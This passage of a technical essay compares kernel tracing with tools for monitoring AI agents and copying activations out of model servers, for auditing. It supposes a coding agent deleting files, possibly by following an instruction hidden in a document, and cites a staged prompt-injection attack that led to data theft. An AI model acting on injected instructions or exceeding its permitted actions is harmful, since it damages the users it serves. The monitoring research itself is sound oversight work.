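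### Agreed names for an agent's operations

System calls have well-established names, but until recently each agent framework had its own names for a request to a model or the use of a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for standardising the records software produces about its own operation, is trying to establish shared names.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for spans, which are records of single operations with a start and an end. The operation name is `invoke_agent` for an agent run and `execute_tool` for the use of a tool. Spans can also include details such as the model's name, the token count, and identifiers for the conversation and the response. The text of prompts and answers is optional because it is likely to contain personal information.

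Like DTrace's statically declared tracing probes, spans cover only the events that a programmer chose to mark. An `execute_tool` span for a shell command records when the command started and ended, but not the other programs it ran. An auditor also has to trust the agent's software to report its own actions, whereas a kernel probe fires whether or not that software cooperates.

Support is growing, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began offering OpenTelemetry traces from its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. But the names are not final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, with the status "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. They were still unstable on 8 October, when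 Fngi (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warned that if a software update renames an attribute, a dashboard that filters by the old name can lose part of its data without any error message. An auditor who finds no tool calls would therefore have to check whether the agent made none or the name had changed. By contrast, DTrace by default will not run a script that names a nonexistent probe.

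Adding the spans also takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes an experiment in which AI agents did much of the work and engineers reviewed it. An instrumented agent can then produce too many spans. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) likens a coding agent's output to "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. DTrace's predicates and aggregations address the same problem.

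### Tracing probes in the serving program

The named functions of the serving software can carry tracing probes too. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProfInfer*, used eBPF to trace llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, often on personal devices. They did not have to modify or recompile it. These are the most informative of the functions they traced:

| Function in llama.cpp | When it runs | What ProfInfer records |
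|---|---|---|
| `llama_decode` | for each forward pass | batch size and duration |
| `ggml_backend_graph_compute_async` | for each group of operations sent to one processor | type of processor and duration |
| `ggml_compute_forward` | for each operation on the CPU | name, type and dimensions of the operation, with hardware counters |
| `ggml_compute_forward_mul_mat_id` | when a layer uses its selected experts | the numbers of those experts |

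The third function comes closest to what DTrace offers in a kernel. One of its arguments points to a structure that llama.cpp's programmers defined, and ProfInfer follows the pointers inside it much as a D script does. ProfInfer can then report, for example, that the program is working on `ffn_out-0`, the last multiplication in the first layer's feed-forward block. So operations in a neural network can have readable names, unlike the individual numbers they produce.

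The fourth function concerns a model's alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts. Zou and colleagues traced a model that had 60 experts per layer and used four at a time. The traced operation took longer when the chosen experts had not been used recently. The model needed 8.9 gigabytes of memory and the computer had 8, so the operating system had to fetch those experts from disk. Knowing the experts by number was enough for this diagnosis, but an auditor could not learn from the number alone what kind of text the model routes to expert 17.

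With every feature on, ProfInfer slowed text generation by 4 percent. Tracing only the first two functions in the table reduced this to 0.1 percent. A built-in llama.cpp option that writes out the model's structure, without timings, made a forward pass 13 percent longer. Part of ProfInfer's 4 percent slowdown comes from detecting lost events. A more efficient buffer reduced the slowdown to 3.1 percent but did not report these losses, which DTrace always counts.

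ProfInfer can also reduce its own effect on users. It calculates the generation speed from the timings of `llama_decode`. If the speed falls below a chosen minimum, such as five tokens per second, its user-space program changes a setting in a shared eBPF map, and the tracing code stops collecting some details. DTrace responds to overload by dropping records, while ProfInfer collects fewer. Either is reasonable for an engineer studying performance, but an auditor would need a log of every change in what ProfInfer collects. The details go missing when the machine is busiest, so any rate calculated from the rest would mostly describe quiet periods.

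All these tests ran on small single-board computers, so they did not cover how data centres usually batch requests from many users.

### Measurement code inside GPU programs

When serving software starts a GPU program, the operating system hands the work to the GPU and cannot observe the individual steps, but eBPF can trace the calls that start the program. *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF* (Grcevski, 2025) describes probes that record when GPU programs launch and when GPU memory is allocated. As with DTrace, an operator can turn these probes on and off while an application runs, but they do not show what happens inside a GPU program.

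*Neutrino* (Huang and Wu, 2025) inserts measurement code into the GPU program itself. The user launches an application through Neutrino, which places a substitute library in front of the GPU manufacturer's driver library. The substitute's functions have the same names as the driver's, so the application calls them without any change to its code. When the application first launches a GPU program, Neutrino extracts the program's assembly code, a readable form of its machine instructions. It inserts the measurement code beside every instruction of a chosen type, such as memory reads, and converts the result back into a runnable program. The substitute launches this version, waits for it to finish, and copies out the readings.

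One of Neutrino's standard measurements records when each block of work starts and ends. Huang and Wu used it on one line of code that fills a large table with zeros. The GPU had divided the job into 32,768 blocks and spent 142,674 cycles scheduling them and 680,869 cycles doing the work. A method that used fewer blocks cut the time from 34,493 to 24,630 nanoseconds.

Simple measurements like this slowed GPU programs by about 4 percent on average. Recording the time and address of every memory access made them seven times slower on average, and one routine thirteen times slower. A predicate would help, but Neutrino does not have one. Its *Tracing DSL and Compiler* lists `if` statements and comparisons as still in development. For now, the measurement code runs at every matching instruction, and users can filter by value only afterwards.

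Unlike DTrace, Neutrino has to be in place when the application starts, so an operator cannot attach it to a running server. It also makes the application wait for each instrumented GPU program to finish, although GPU software normally gains speed by not waiting. Neutrino rejects measurement code that would overwrite the original program's registers or change its order of execution, and Huang and Wu found no significant differences in output with and without Neutrino. But they acknowledge that these checks are incomplete and faulty measurement code could still make a program hang.

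Neutrino can read the inputs and outputs of an instruction, as well as times and addresses. An auditor could in principle use it to capture part of an activation as the GPU computes it. The auditor would get a number from a register and, with the serving software's records, might work out which user, token and layer it belonged to. They would still need another way to find out what the number represented.

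### Which requests led this agent to delete files?

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has been deleting files and wants to know which users' requests led to this. The obvious place to start is the deletions themselves. Neither AgentSight nor Agent-Warden lists deletion among the operations it records, but it is easy to trace. On Linux, the usual command for deleting a file, `rm`, uses the system call `unlinkat`, and the following D script records each success:

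```
syscall::unlinkat:entry
/progenyof($1)/                      /* the agent and its descendants */
{
    self->path = copyinstr(arg1);    /* the file's name */
}

syscall::unlinkat:return
/self->path != NULL && errno == 0/   /* only if the deletion succeeded */
{
    printf("%Y %d %s %s\n", walltimestamp, pid, execname, self->path);
}

syscall::unlinkat:return
{
    self->path = 0;
}
```

The operator supplies the agent's process number as `$1`. For each deletion, the script prints the time, process number, program name and file name. A complete script would need more clauses, because programs can also delete a file with the older call `unlink` or destroy its contents by overwriting it. The printed file name may lack its directory, and `progenyof` can lose track of a process whose parent has ended. AgentSight's family tree avoids the last problem by recording each process as it starts.

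The more serious limitation is that a tracing probe can't record events that happened before it was attached. If the company learns on Wednesday about a deletion on Tuesday, a script attached on Wednesday will only record later deletions. DTrace's engineers could start tracing late because the slow server in Colorado was still slow, but an agent may delete an important file only once. Because deletions are rare compared with other system calls, the company could record them all the time and save the measurements that add more overhead for later.

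The next step is to connect each deletion with a response from the model. In the easiest case, the response contains the command `rm old_notes.txt`, and moments later a process started by the agent deletes a file of that name. All three of AgentSight's clues then agree. If the response contains `make clean`, the command may delete two hundred files whose names are not in the response. The family tree still connects them to the `make` process, and the text of the command connects that process to the response. Finding the response is harder if the agent edits a cleanup script that the machine runs every night, because the deletion then happens hours later, in a process that the agent did not start. Agent-Warden's marks would link the deletion to the agent, and the auditor could follow the recorded links back to the edit and use the time of the edit to find the response.

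From there, it is usually easy to trace the activity back to the user. An agent normally sends the conversation so far with each request to the model, so the text that AgentSight copies should include what the user asked. If one agent serves several people at once, OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier can help separate them. The response identifier might also let the model's provider find the matching entry in its own records.

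The auditor can now list each deletion with the command behind it, the model's response and the user's request. This answers the company's question about which requests came before the deletions and what steps connected them. The list does not explain why the model generated the commands to delete those files. A user may have asked the agent to tidy up, and the model may have interpreted the request too broadly. It may have confused two directories, or followed an instruction hidden in a document. The system calls could be identical in all three cases.

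The recorded text can narrow down why the agent issued a command. In AgentSight's staged attack, the trace linked the agent's visit to the malicious page with the theft that followed, which makes the hidden instruction the likely cause. The auditor could test this explanation by removing the suspicious text from the conversation, much as the engineers in Colorado tested theirs by stopping the stock ticker. Because the model's answers vary, the auditor would have to run the edited conversation many times to see whether the model still issues the command. This could show that the text made a difference, but not how the model had interpreted it.

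The "intent stream" that Zheng and colleagues describe contains only copies of the model's prompts and responses. If the model outputs an explanation for deleting a file, that explanation may not match the computation that produced the command. The second model's assessment is an interpretation of the same text. When an ordinary program deletes a file, an engineer who traces the deletion can usually open the source code and read the condition that led to it. The engineer can't find such a condition in code for the model's decision, because whatever distinguished the deleted files from the others was in the model's activations, which neither the system calls nor the network traffic contain.

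## Copying activations out of a running model server

A model server soon overwrites most activations, so an auditor has to copy them out while the server is answering requests. These servers can offer only part of what DTrace offers in a kernel, because the techniques that make them fast also make their internal values hard to reach.

### Forward hooks

Developers write most open language models in PyTorch, a framework for neural networks. A PyTorch model is a set of nested modules, such as a layer, the attention block inside it and a single multiplication inside that block. Every module has a name, such as `model.layers.16`, and a function, `forward()`, that does its calculation. A hook is code that PyTorch calls when a chosen part of a model runs. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, hooks are possible because other code runs each module through a wrapper, `__call__()`. After `forward()`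 finishes, the wrapper passes the module's inputs and output to any forward hooks attached to that module.

Forward hooks work much like DTrace's function boundary tracing. One line of Python attaches a hook to a loaded model and another removes it, with no restart. Both methods are limited to boundaries, so if a module computes five intermediate results and returns the last, a forward hook doesn't receive the other four. But hooks are much less safe than D scripts. A hook can run any Python code, including code that never finishes, and if it returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the module's output.

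*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents AMS, a tool that checks whether someone has altered a model's safety training. The sample code attaches a forward hook to layer 16 of a Llama model served by vLLM and saves the last row of the layer's output to a file. The output has one row for each token in the batch, so the last row belongs to the last request in the batch. This works when AMS tests a model with one prompt at a time. In a busy server that batches requests from several users, the same code would save the activations for only one user's token.

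The code may also save the wrong numbers. According to *VERS* (2026), vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts, which a hook must add together to get the full stream. The AMS sample keeps only the first part. If its Llama model follows that layout, the file contains one block's latest contribution instead of the stream. The hook would run without an error, and the list would have the expected length.

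### Compiled models and recorded GPU work

AMS has to start vLLM in "eager" mode to use its hook. In this mode, Python launches each operation separately. The setting turns off compilation and CUDA graphs, according to vLLM's debugging guide.

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, converts a model's Python code into optimised GPU programs. It used to ignore hooks. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026) describes the current behaviour. The compiler now also follows the wrapper code that calls hooks, so it includes any hooks in place before compilation. By default, adding or removing hooks later does not change the compiled model. A setting makes PyTorch check for such changes and recompile, but the checks slow the model down.

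vLLM compiles models by default, and vLLM's *torch.compile integration* guarantees that all compilation finishes before the server handles any request. An auditor who attached an ordinary hook after that would probably get neither an error nor any data.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU work that the server replays as one unit. As *CoRun* (2026) explains, generating a token takes many short GPU programs, and launching each one separately adds time on the CPU and in the GPU's driver. With a graph, one launch starts the whole sequence. To create the graph, the server runs a normal forward pass while the GPU software records every operation and its dependencies, as *Foundry* (2026) describes.

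The graph contains only GPU work, so a Python hook can run while the graph is being recorded but does not run again when it is replayed. Each replay also uses the same memory addresses and sizes. Servers therefore record graphs for several batch sizes and pad smaller batches with dummy tokens. In CoRun's example, a batch of 31 tokens runs on a graph for 32. Anyone who copies the resulting table has to discard the extra row, which belongs to no user.

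Servers don't always record the whole pass. vLLM can leave attention outside the graphs and record the stretches between one attention block and the next. *Breakable CUDA graph* describes a similar arrangement in SGLang, another serving program, which runs chosen functions normally between recorded segments and does this by default for prefill on Nvidia GPUs. Python code can run in these gaps, but each extra gap loses some of the graph's speed advantage. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports tests in which one tool that interrupts the graph this way to alter activations lost up to 39 percent of its throughput.

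### Attention scores that never reach memory

A fused GPU program combines several operations and keeps the intermediate results in on-chip memory. Those results never reach the GPU's main memory, so a hook has nothing to copy. Similarly, when a compiler merges a small kernel function into its caller, DTrace has no function boundary to instrument.

Attention scores are the main example. Each attention block has several heads, and for every token, each head calculates how much weight to give each token up to that point. If $s_c$ measures how well the current token matches token $c$, then the weight of token $c$ among $n$ tokens is

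$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, a full table of attention weights would have 256 million entries for each head in each layer. FlashAttention, the usual fused program, avoids storing this table. It works through the earlier tokens in blocks, keeps a running total for the denominator, and adds each block's contribution to the result. It discards the individual scores as it goes, before the final denominator, and hence the final weights, can be computed.

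Blum and colleagues wrote a variant, FlashInspect, that saves the large weights. Suppose the user wants every weight of at least 0.1. If a token's numerator is 2 and the running total is 10, its provisional weight is 0.2, so FlashInspect keeps it. If the total reaches 40 by the end, the final weight is 0.05, and FlashInspect discards it. A token that starts below 0.1 can't reach 0.1 later, because the total only grows. FlashInspect therefore finds every weight the user wants, and at most ten tokens can qualify because the weights add up to 1.

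Like DTrace's speculative tracing, FlashInspect records data provisionally and selects what to keep later. If its temporary storage overflows, it marks the request's output as incomplete, though no overflow occurred in the tests. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect increased the average time between output tokens by 4.9 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for calculating the scores a second time. A fused calculation can therefore be inspected, but in this case doing so required a new version of the GPU program.

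### DMI-Lib

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool that works with compilation and CUDA graphs. It includes the copying in the recorded GPU work.

DMI-Lib's basic component, a HookPoint, is a PyTorch module that returns its input unchanged. When data passes through, it launches a small GPU program that copies the data to a reserved area of the GPU's memory. A developer can add a HookPoint with two lines in the model's code and place it between any two operations, not only at a module's boundary. DMI-Lib installs the HookPoints before vLLM records its graphs, so every replay includes the copying.

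HookPoints are therefore closer to DTrace's statically declared tracing probes than to function boundary tracing, but they are less flexible. An operator can enable a declared probe in Solaris at any time, whereas DMI-Lib's users choose the active HookPoints before a run begins. Inactive HookPoints add no work to the graph and so cause no delay, but switching one on later would require recording the graph again.

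The copied data travels through a pair of ring buffers, each a fixed region of memory in which the writer returns to the start after reaching the end.

1. The GPU copies the activation into a large ring in its own memory, which is fast because the data does not leave the GPU.
2. It then writes a 64-byte note into a second ring, in memory that the host computer can check cheaply. The note gives the location and length of the data and marks it as ready.
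3. A thread on the host watches for these notes, collects several and copies the data to the host's memory while the GPU continues with its next work.
4. The host matches each copy with the next entry in a list of requests, token positions and data types. DMI-Lib prepared this list before the pass, when the server had already fixed the batch.
5. Finally, the host divides the data by request and token and sends it to a database.

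DTrace, too, lets one side write while the other reads, using two buffers on each processor. DMI-Lib must also work out whose data it has copied. It does this on the host because stopping the GPU to check would cause too much delay. The host matches the GPU's records to its own list by order alone, so the two must always correspond entry for entry.

Yu and colleagues tested the tool with seven HookPoints per layer (224 to 280 per model) on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models processed batches of stored requests on one GPU. The table gives the extra running time for DMI-Lib, for ordinary PyTorch hooks and for NNsight, a research library for inspecting and editing a model's internals.

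| Tool | Lowest overhead | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| PyTorch forward hooks | 34.0% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
| NNsight | 54.1% | 62.3% | 71.2% |

The difference arises partly because DMI-Lib preserves the optimised GPU work and partly because it copies data without making the GPU wait. A smaller test suggests that preserving the GPU work matters more. When the researchers replaced the ring buffers with Python-style hooks, the overhead for generating a token rose from 5 to 64 percent, and nearly all of the increase came from slower computation.

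The tests in the table used Hugging Face's model library, which is more common in research than in large services, and a database held in memory. In another test, the run took about 5 percent longer with the database on disk than with no database, and 1 percent longer with the database in memory.

Yu and colleagues copied the activations at every layer of a model served live with vLLM. The average overhead was about 6 percent at moderate load. With up to 16 requests a second, each token took less than 10 percent longer to generate, for example 7.3 milliseconds instead of 7.0. IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook slowed serving much more. Even at one request a second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in, and each further token took five to eight times as long. Every hook stopped the GPU to copy its data and prevented the use of CUDA graphs.

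Those latencies apply to an early version. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a redesign that builds copying into the graphs by default, as DMI-Lib does. Ordinary PyTorch hooks remain available, but only in eager mode. Ko and colleagues call the new overhead small but give no figure.

### Switching a probe on without a restart

Without special support, adding a measurement to a server that uses CUDA graphs requires restarting it. Blum and colleagues measured restart times of 28 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 60 seconds for larger models, and most of that time was spent recording graphs. During a restart, the server cannot answer requests and loses the stored values of every request in progress. A provider with many copies of a model could restart them one at a time, but each copy would still have to finish or drop its current requests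 first.

Their system, ORIGAMI, avoids the restart for measurements that the operator has installed in advance. When vLLM starts, ORIGAMI adds the GPU programs for all these measurements to the recorded graphs. It can then turn one off in microseconds, between two passes, by having the GPU driver skip the relevant parts of the graph. AMD's *hipgraphnodesetenabled Interface Reference* documents the same facility for AMD's graphs, where a disabled part acts as an empty one until someone enables it again. Declared tracing probes in Solaris work similarly when disabled.

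In one test, six measurements and interventions together reduced throughput by 9.7 percent. The researchers turned them off one by one while the server was running, and with all six off it ran as fast as plain vLLM. For these six, ORIGAMI met DTrace's requirement of zero probe effect when disabled. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that it does not meet this requirement for measurements that need a value from the middle of a fused calculation. ORIGAMI must split the calculation to get that value and cannot yet fuse it again when the measurement is off, so part of the slowdown remains.

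ORIGAMI's small language has a counterpart to D's predicates. One example program compares an activation at layer 12 with a stored list of numbers. If the two are similar enough, the program changes the activations at later layers so that the model refuses the request. In DTrace's terms this would be a destructive action, and an auditor who only wants to measure should not have permission to use it. ORIGAMI checks that a condition comes before the change that depends on it, and that each statement gives the right kind of data. It does not verify GPU programs that users supply, or prevent one measurement from overwriting another's memory. The kernel's checks give D's users much stronger protection.

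Other serving tools also require operators to make most decisions at launch. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a built-in way to save activations from layers chosen at launch. By default it saves activations only for the prompt's tokens, though individual requests can include the generated tokens as well. The operator must turn off the option that splits a long prompt across several passes. SGLang's *Model Hooks* describes ordinary forward hooks, which an operator lists in a configuration file. If a name in that file matches no module, SGLang logs a warning and starts anyway.

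| Tool | What it can read | What can change while the server runs |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | the output of layers chosen at launch | whether to save generated tokens, for each request |
| SGLang's hooks | inputs and outputs of chosen modules | nothing, through this interface |
| DMI-Lib | data at HookPoints chosen before the run | which requests to copy |
| vLLM Hook v1 | layer outputs and the inputs to attention | what to copy for each request |
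| ORIGAMI | eight kinds of location in a layer, including attention scores | which installed measurements run, and for which requests |

None of these tools lets an auditor start reading activations at an arbitrary new point in a compiled model without slowing the server. They work best for questions the operator could foresee. As with the deleted files, an auditor can answer a question about last week only if the measurement was already running then or the operator can recompute the activations from its logs.

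### Too much data to keep

A typical model with 8 billion parameters, such as the Llama model in several of these tests, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Each number normally takes two bytes, so one reading per layer comes to

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes per token}$$

At 10,000 tokens a second, this is about 2.6 gigabytes a second, or 226 terabytes a day. That speed is realistic, since ORIGAMI's test server handled about 7,000 tokens a second with two GPUs. Copying data at that rate is feasible, but few operators would want to store it for long.

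The amount of data rises quickly with more detailed readings. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, found that the tool's fullest setting for vLLM copied about 13 times as much data per token as reading only the layer outputs. At that ratio, the example would require copying 34 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the theoretical maximum of a standard 16-lane PCIe 4.0 connection between a GPU and its host.

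When the GPU produces data faster than the connection can remove it, the ring buffer fills. A larger buffer only delays this. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded DMI-Lib by copying data at 325 points, including complete tables of attention weights, while the model only processed prompts. Running time increased by 575 to 726 percent, compared with 807 percent for PyTorch hooks.

By default, DMI-Lib keeps all the data and makes the model wait, an approach that DTrace's designers rejected. Its alternative policy gives up some data instead. Before each pass, DMI-Lib chooses which requests to copy and writes the list to memory that the GPU program reads, so the recorded graph stays the same. In the overload test, this policy reduced the slowdown from 692 to 56 percent, which is still too much for most live services.

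Users can choose how DMI-Lib decides which requests to drop. One rule drops the newest first, since older requests are likely to finish sooner and leave a complete record. Another protects requests that match a condition, such as a particular opening phrase. An advantage of dropping whole requests, rather than skipping single records as DTrace does, is that an auditor could use a log of the decisions to identify exactly which conversations lack readings. But, as with ProfInfer, the gaps would fall in the busiest periods. An auditor who wanted a fair weekly rate would do better to choose a random sample of requests in advance, small enough for the connection to handle.

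The more effective remedy is to reduce the data where it arises, as DTrace did. Reading one layer instead of 32 cuts the data rate in the example from 2.6 gigabytes a second to 82 megabytes. An activation probe on the GPU can then turn each token's 4,096 numbers into a single four-byte score. That leaves 40 kilobytes a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes a day, which is 1/65,536 of the original amount. ORIGAMI works this way, copying only small results such as scores to the host at the end of a pass. IBM's *vLLM Hook* offers a simpler reduction by letting users save only the last token's activation, which keeps the delay low however long the prompt is.

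The server could go further and keep only a count of the scores above a threshold. Counts from different GPUs can be added together, as DTrace's aggregations require, so a week's total would fit in a few bytes. But nobody could use that total to find the conversations behind it. Keeping each score with its request number makes this possible and takes little space. Even then, nobody can apply an improved classifier to activations that the server has discarded.

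Heavier analysis on the GPU competes with the model for memory. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, needs far more memory than a simple classifier. In one of ORIGAMI's tests, five of them occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, and the server could handle only about 35 requests at once. After ORIGAMI turned them off and reclaimed the memory, the server could handle about 50.

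### Models split across several GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers, so one GPU computes the activations at layer 20 and another computes those at layer 60. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculation within each layer, and each GPU may hold only part of an intermediate result.

DMI-Lib gives every GPU its own ring buffers and labels each record with the GPU's position in the arrangement, so the data can be combined during later analysis rather than during the pass. With this method, the overhead was between 1.7 and 3.3 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model split across GPUs by tensor parallelism. *FlexModel* (2023), an earlier research tool, collects the pieces first so that a hook receives the complete activation. This is easier for the person writing the hook, but the GPUs have to exchange data before the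 hook can run.

The residual stream is easier to copy because, under tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine their results at the end of each block and all end up with an identical copy of the stream. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, reads it from just one GPU in each group. It also uses vLLM's own records of where each request begins in the batch, which avoids the mistake in the AMS sample. In a test that saved one layer's activations for all tokens, vLLM-Lens was about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM.

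The institute also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 test conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model spread over four machines. The evaluation took four minutes and 26 seconds. Such readings are therefore possible on very large models, but this was a research run on stored conversations. A live service with thousands of users would be a harder test.

### When the measurement changes the answer

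DTrace's probe effect is mostly a slowdown. The traced function takes longer but still returns the same result. Copying an activation can change the result itself, even if the copying code never writes to the model.

The cause is rounding. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while GPU programs often calculate with 32 bits. Suppose a fused program produces 1.003 in the middle of a calculation. It can pass that value straight to the next step. If there is a HookPoint between the two steps, the program first has to store the value in memory as bfloat16, which rounds it to 1, and the next step starts from the rounded value.

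Yu and colleagues tested this by adding different kinds of HookPoints to a model with 0.6 billion parameters in vLLM. Most left the output bit-for-bit identical. Copying the queries and keys, the two sets of numbers from which a model calculates its attention scores, changed the output in bfloat16 but not in a 32-bit format. HookPoints on the feed-forward block had no effect in either format. These results give a rough idea of which points are safe, but a different compiler may fuse different operations, so an auditor would need to repeat the comparison on the system being audited.

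The changes are small, and the model will usually choose the same next token. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Blum and colleagues tested ORIGAMI for this and found that it produced the same tokens as plain vLLM whenever no measurement was deliberately altering activations. This is a weaker result than identical bits, but users would not notice numerical differences that leave the tokens unchanged.

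One of the models ran slightly faster with some of ORIGAMI's measurements than without them. The researchers traced this to the added code and buffers, which had shifted the model's data to more favourable positions in memory.

The safest arrangement for an auditor is to leave the same copying code in the graph all the time and vary only which requests it saves activations from. Any rounding it causes then affects every request equally, and the auditor measures the same model that users receive. If an operator instead installs a new HookPoint for an investigation, the auditor should first compare outputs with and without it, using the server's normal numerical format and greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. Otherwise, the outputs could differ just because tokens were chosen at random.

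## Why activations have addresses but no labels

An auditor who has copied activations out of a server knows where each number came from, such as entry 1,203 of the residual stream after layer 16, at the fortieth token of one user's request. That address is as precise as the DTrace probe name `fbt:ufs:ufs_mount:entry`, and the auditor can return to it on every later request. But the name `ufs_mount` also describes what the function does on every call, though its programmers may rename it in a later release. Entry 1,203 has no such fixed role. It takes a value on every request, whether the user wants a poem or a tax calculation, because every request passes through layer 16.

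Processor registers have the same problem. A register may hold a file size at one instruction and a memory address at the next. Engineers can still interpret it because the compiler can record which variable the register holds at each point in the program. Compiled software can also carry a symbol table, which matches addresses in the program with names from the source code. Training a neural network produces neither of these records.

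### Three concepts in two numbers

Researchers can't simply label each entry in an activation, because a neuron, a single unit in a network, often responds in contexts that have nothing in common, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. It can do this if each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of entries, instead of an entry of its own.

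Suppose an activation of only two numbers has to represent three concepts: file deletion, French and poetry. Their directions can point 120 degrees apart:

$$d = (1,\ 0) \qquad f = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad p = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read how strongly a concept is present, multiply the activation by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and add the results. For a text about deletion and nothing else, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for deletion is 1, but French and poetry each read −0.5, although neither is present. These false readings are interference. They do no harm here, since the next step of the calculation can set negative values to zero. Combinations are harder:

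| Text | Activation | Deletion | French | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about deletion | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| about deletion, in French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a French poem about deletion | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two concepts are present, each is measured at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

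Neither entry is much use on its own. The first responds to three unrelated things, with a value of 1 for deletion and −0.5 for either French or poetry. An auditor who saw only a value of 0.5 in this entry could not tell whether the text had a weak trace of deletion or was in French and entirely about deletion.

A real model has much more room. In an activation with 4,096 entries, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, compared with 0.5 in the example. The space can hold far more than 4,096 directions with little interference, provided few concepts are active at once. If a hundred other concepts are active at full strength, their interference partly cancels and typically adds up to about √100/64, or 0.16. But Paulo and Belrose mention research suggesting that models also represent some things in ways that no single direction captures.

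### Sparse autoencoders as a symbol table

The three directions in the example were known in advance. In a real model, somebody has to find them, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do so. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

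The encoder takes an activation *h*, multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant. The function σ then sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones too, to zero. The result, *z*, has one entry for each feature in the dictionary. There are many more features than entries in the activation, but most of them are zero for any one token. The decoder works in the opposite direction. Each column of its matrix is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds these directions together in the proportions given by *z*. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

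$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using many features, which in the simplest design is the sum of the entries in *z*. Training needs the penalty because different combinations of features can produce the same activation. In the example, the activation (1, 0) equals one unit of deletion, but it also equals two units of deletion plus one each of French and poetry, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. Both answers have no error, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so training favours deletion alone. A common alternative, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

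At this stage the dictionary contains only numbered features. To label one, researchers collect passages in which it is active and have a language model describe what they share. To test these labels, Paulo and Belrose took 100 passages in which each feature was active and 100 in which it was not, and scored how well the description separated them. A perfect description scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. A feature's label is therefore a guess from examples, with a measurable error rate, whereas a programmer chose the name `ufs_mount` before the function ever ran.

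The rebuilt activation also differs from the original. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always answering with the average. The unexplained share depends on the size of the dictionary and on how many features may be active. Like DTrace's count of dropped records, it measures how much is missing without revealing what. An auditor who finds no active feature for deception can't rule out that the relevant information was in the remainder.

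The dictionary's output can be overwhelming. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, many of them about syntax or the choice of individual words. Its researchers have tried averaging the residual stream over a whole conversational turn before applying the dictionary.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

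A symbol table would be a poor guide if rebuilding it changed most of the names. Paulo and Belrose tested whether dictionaries have this problem. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, in the same order, and varied only the random numbers from which training started. They then matched the features one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

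For Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, two dictionaries of 32,768 features had 42 percent of their features in common. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the overlap was only 30 percent. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one were still missing from the other eight.

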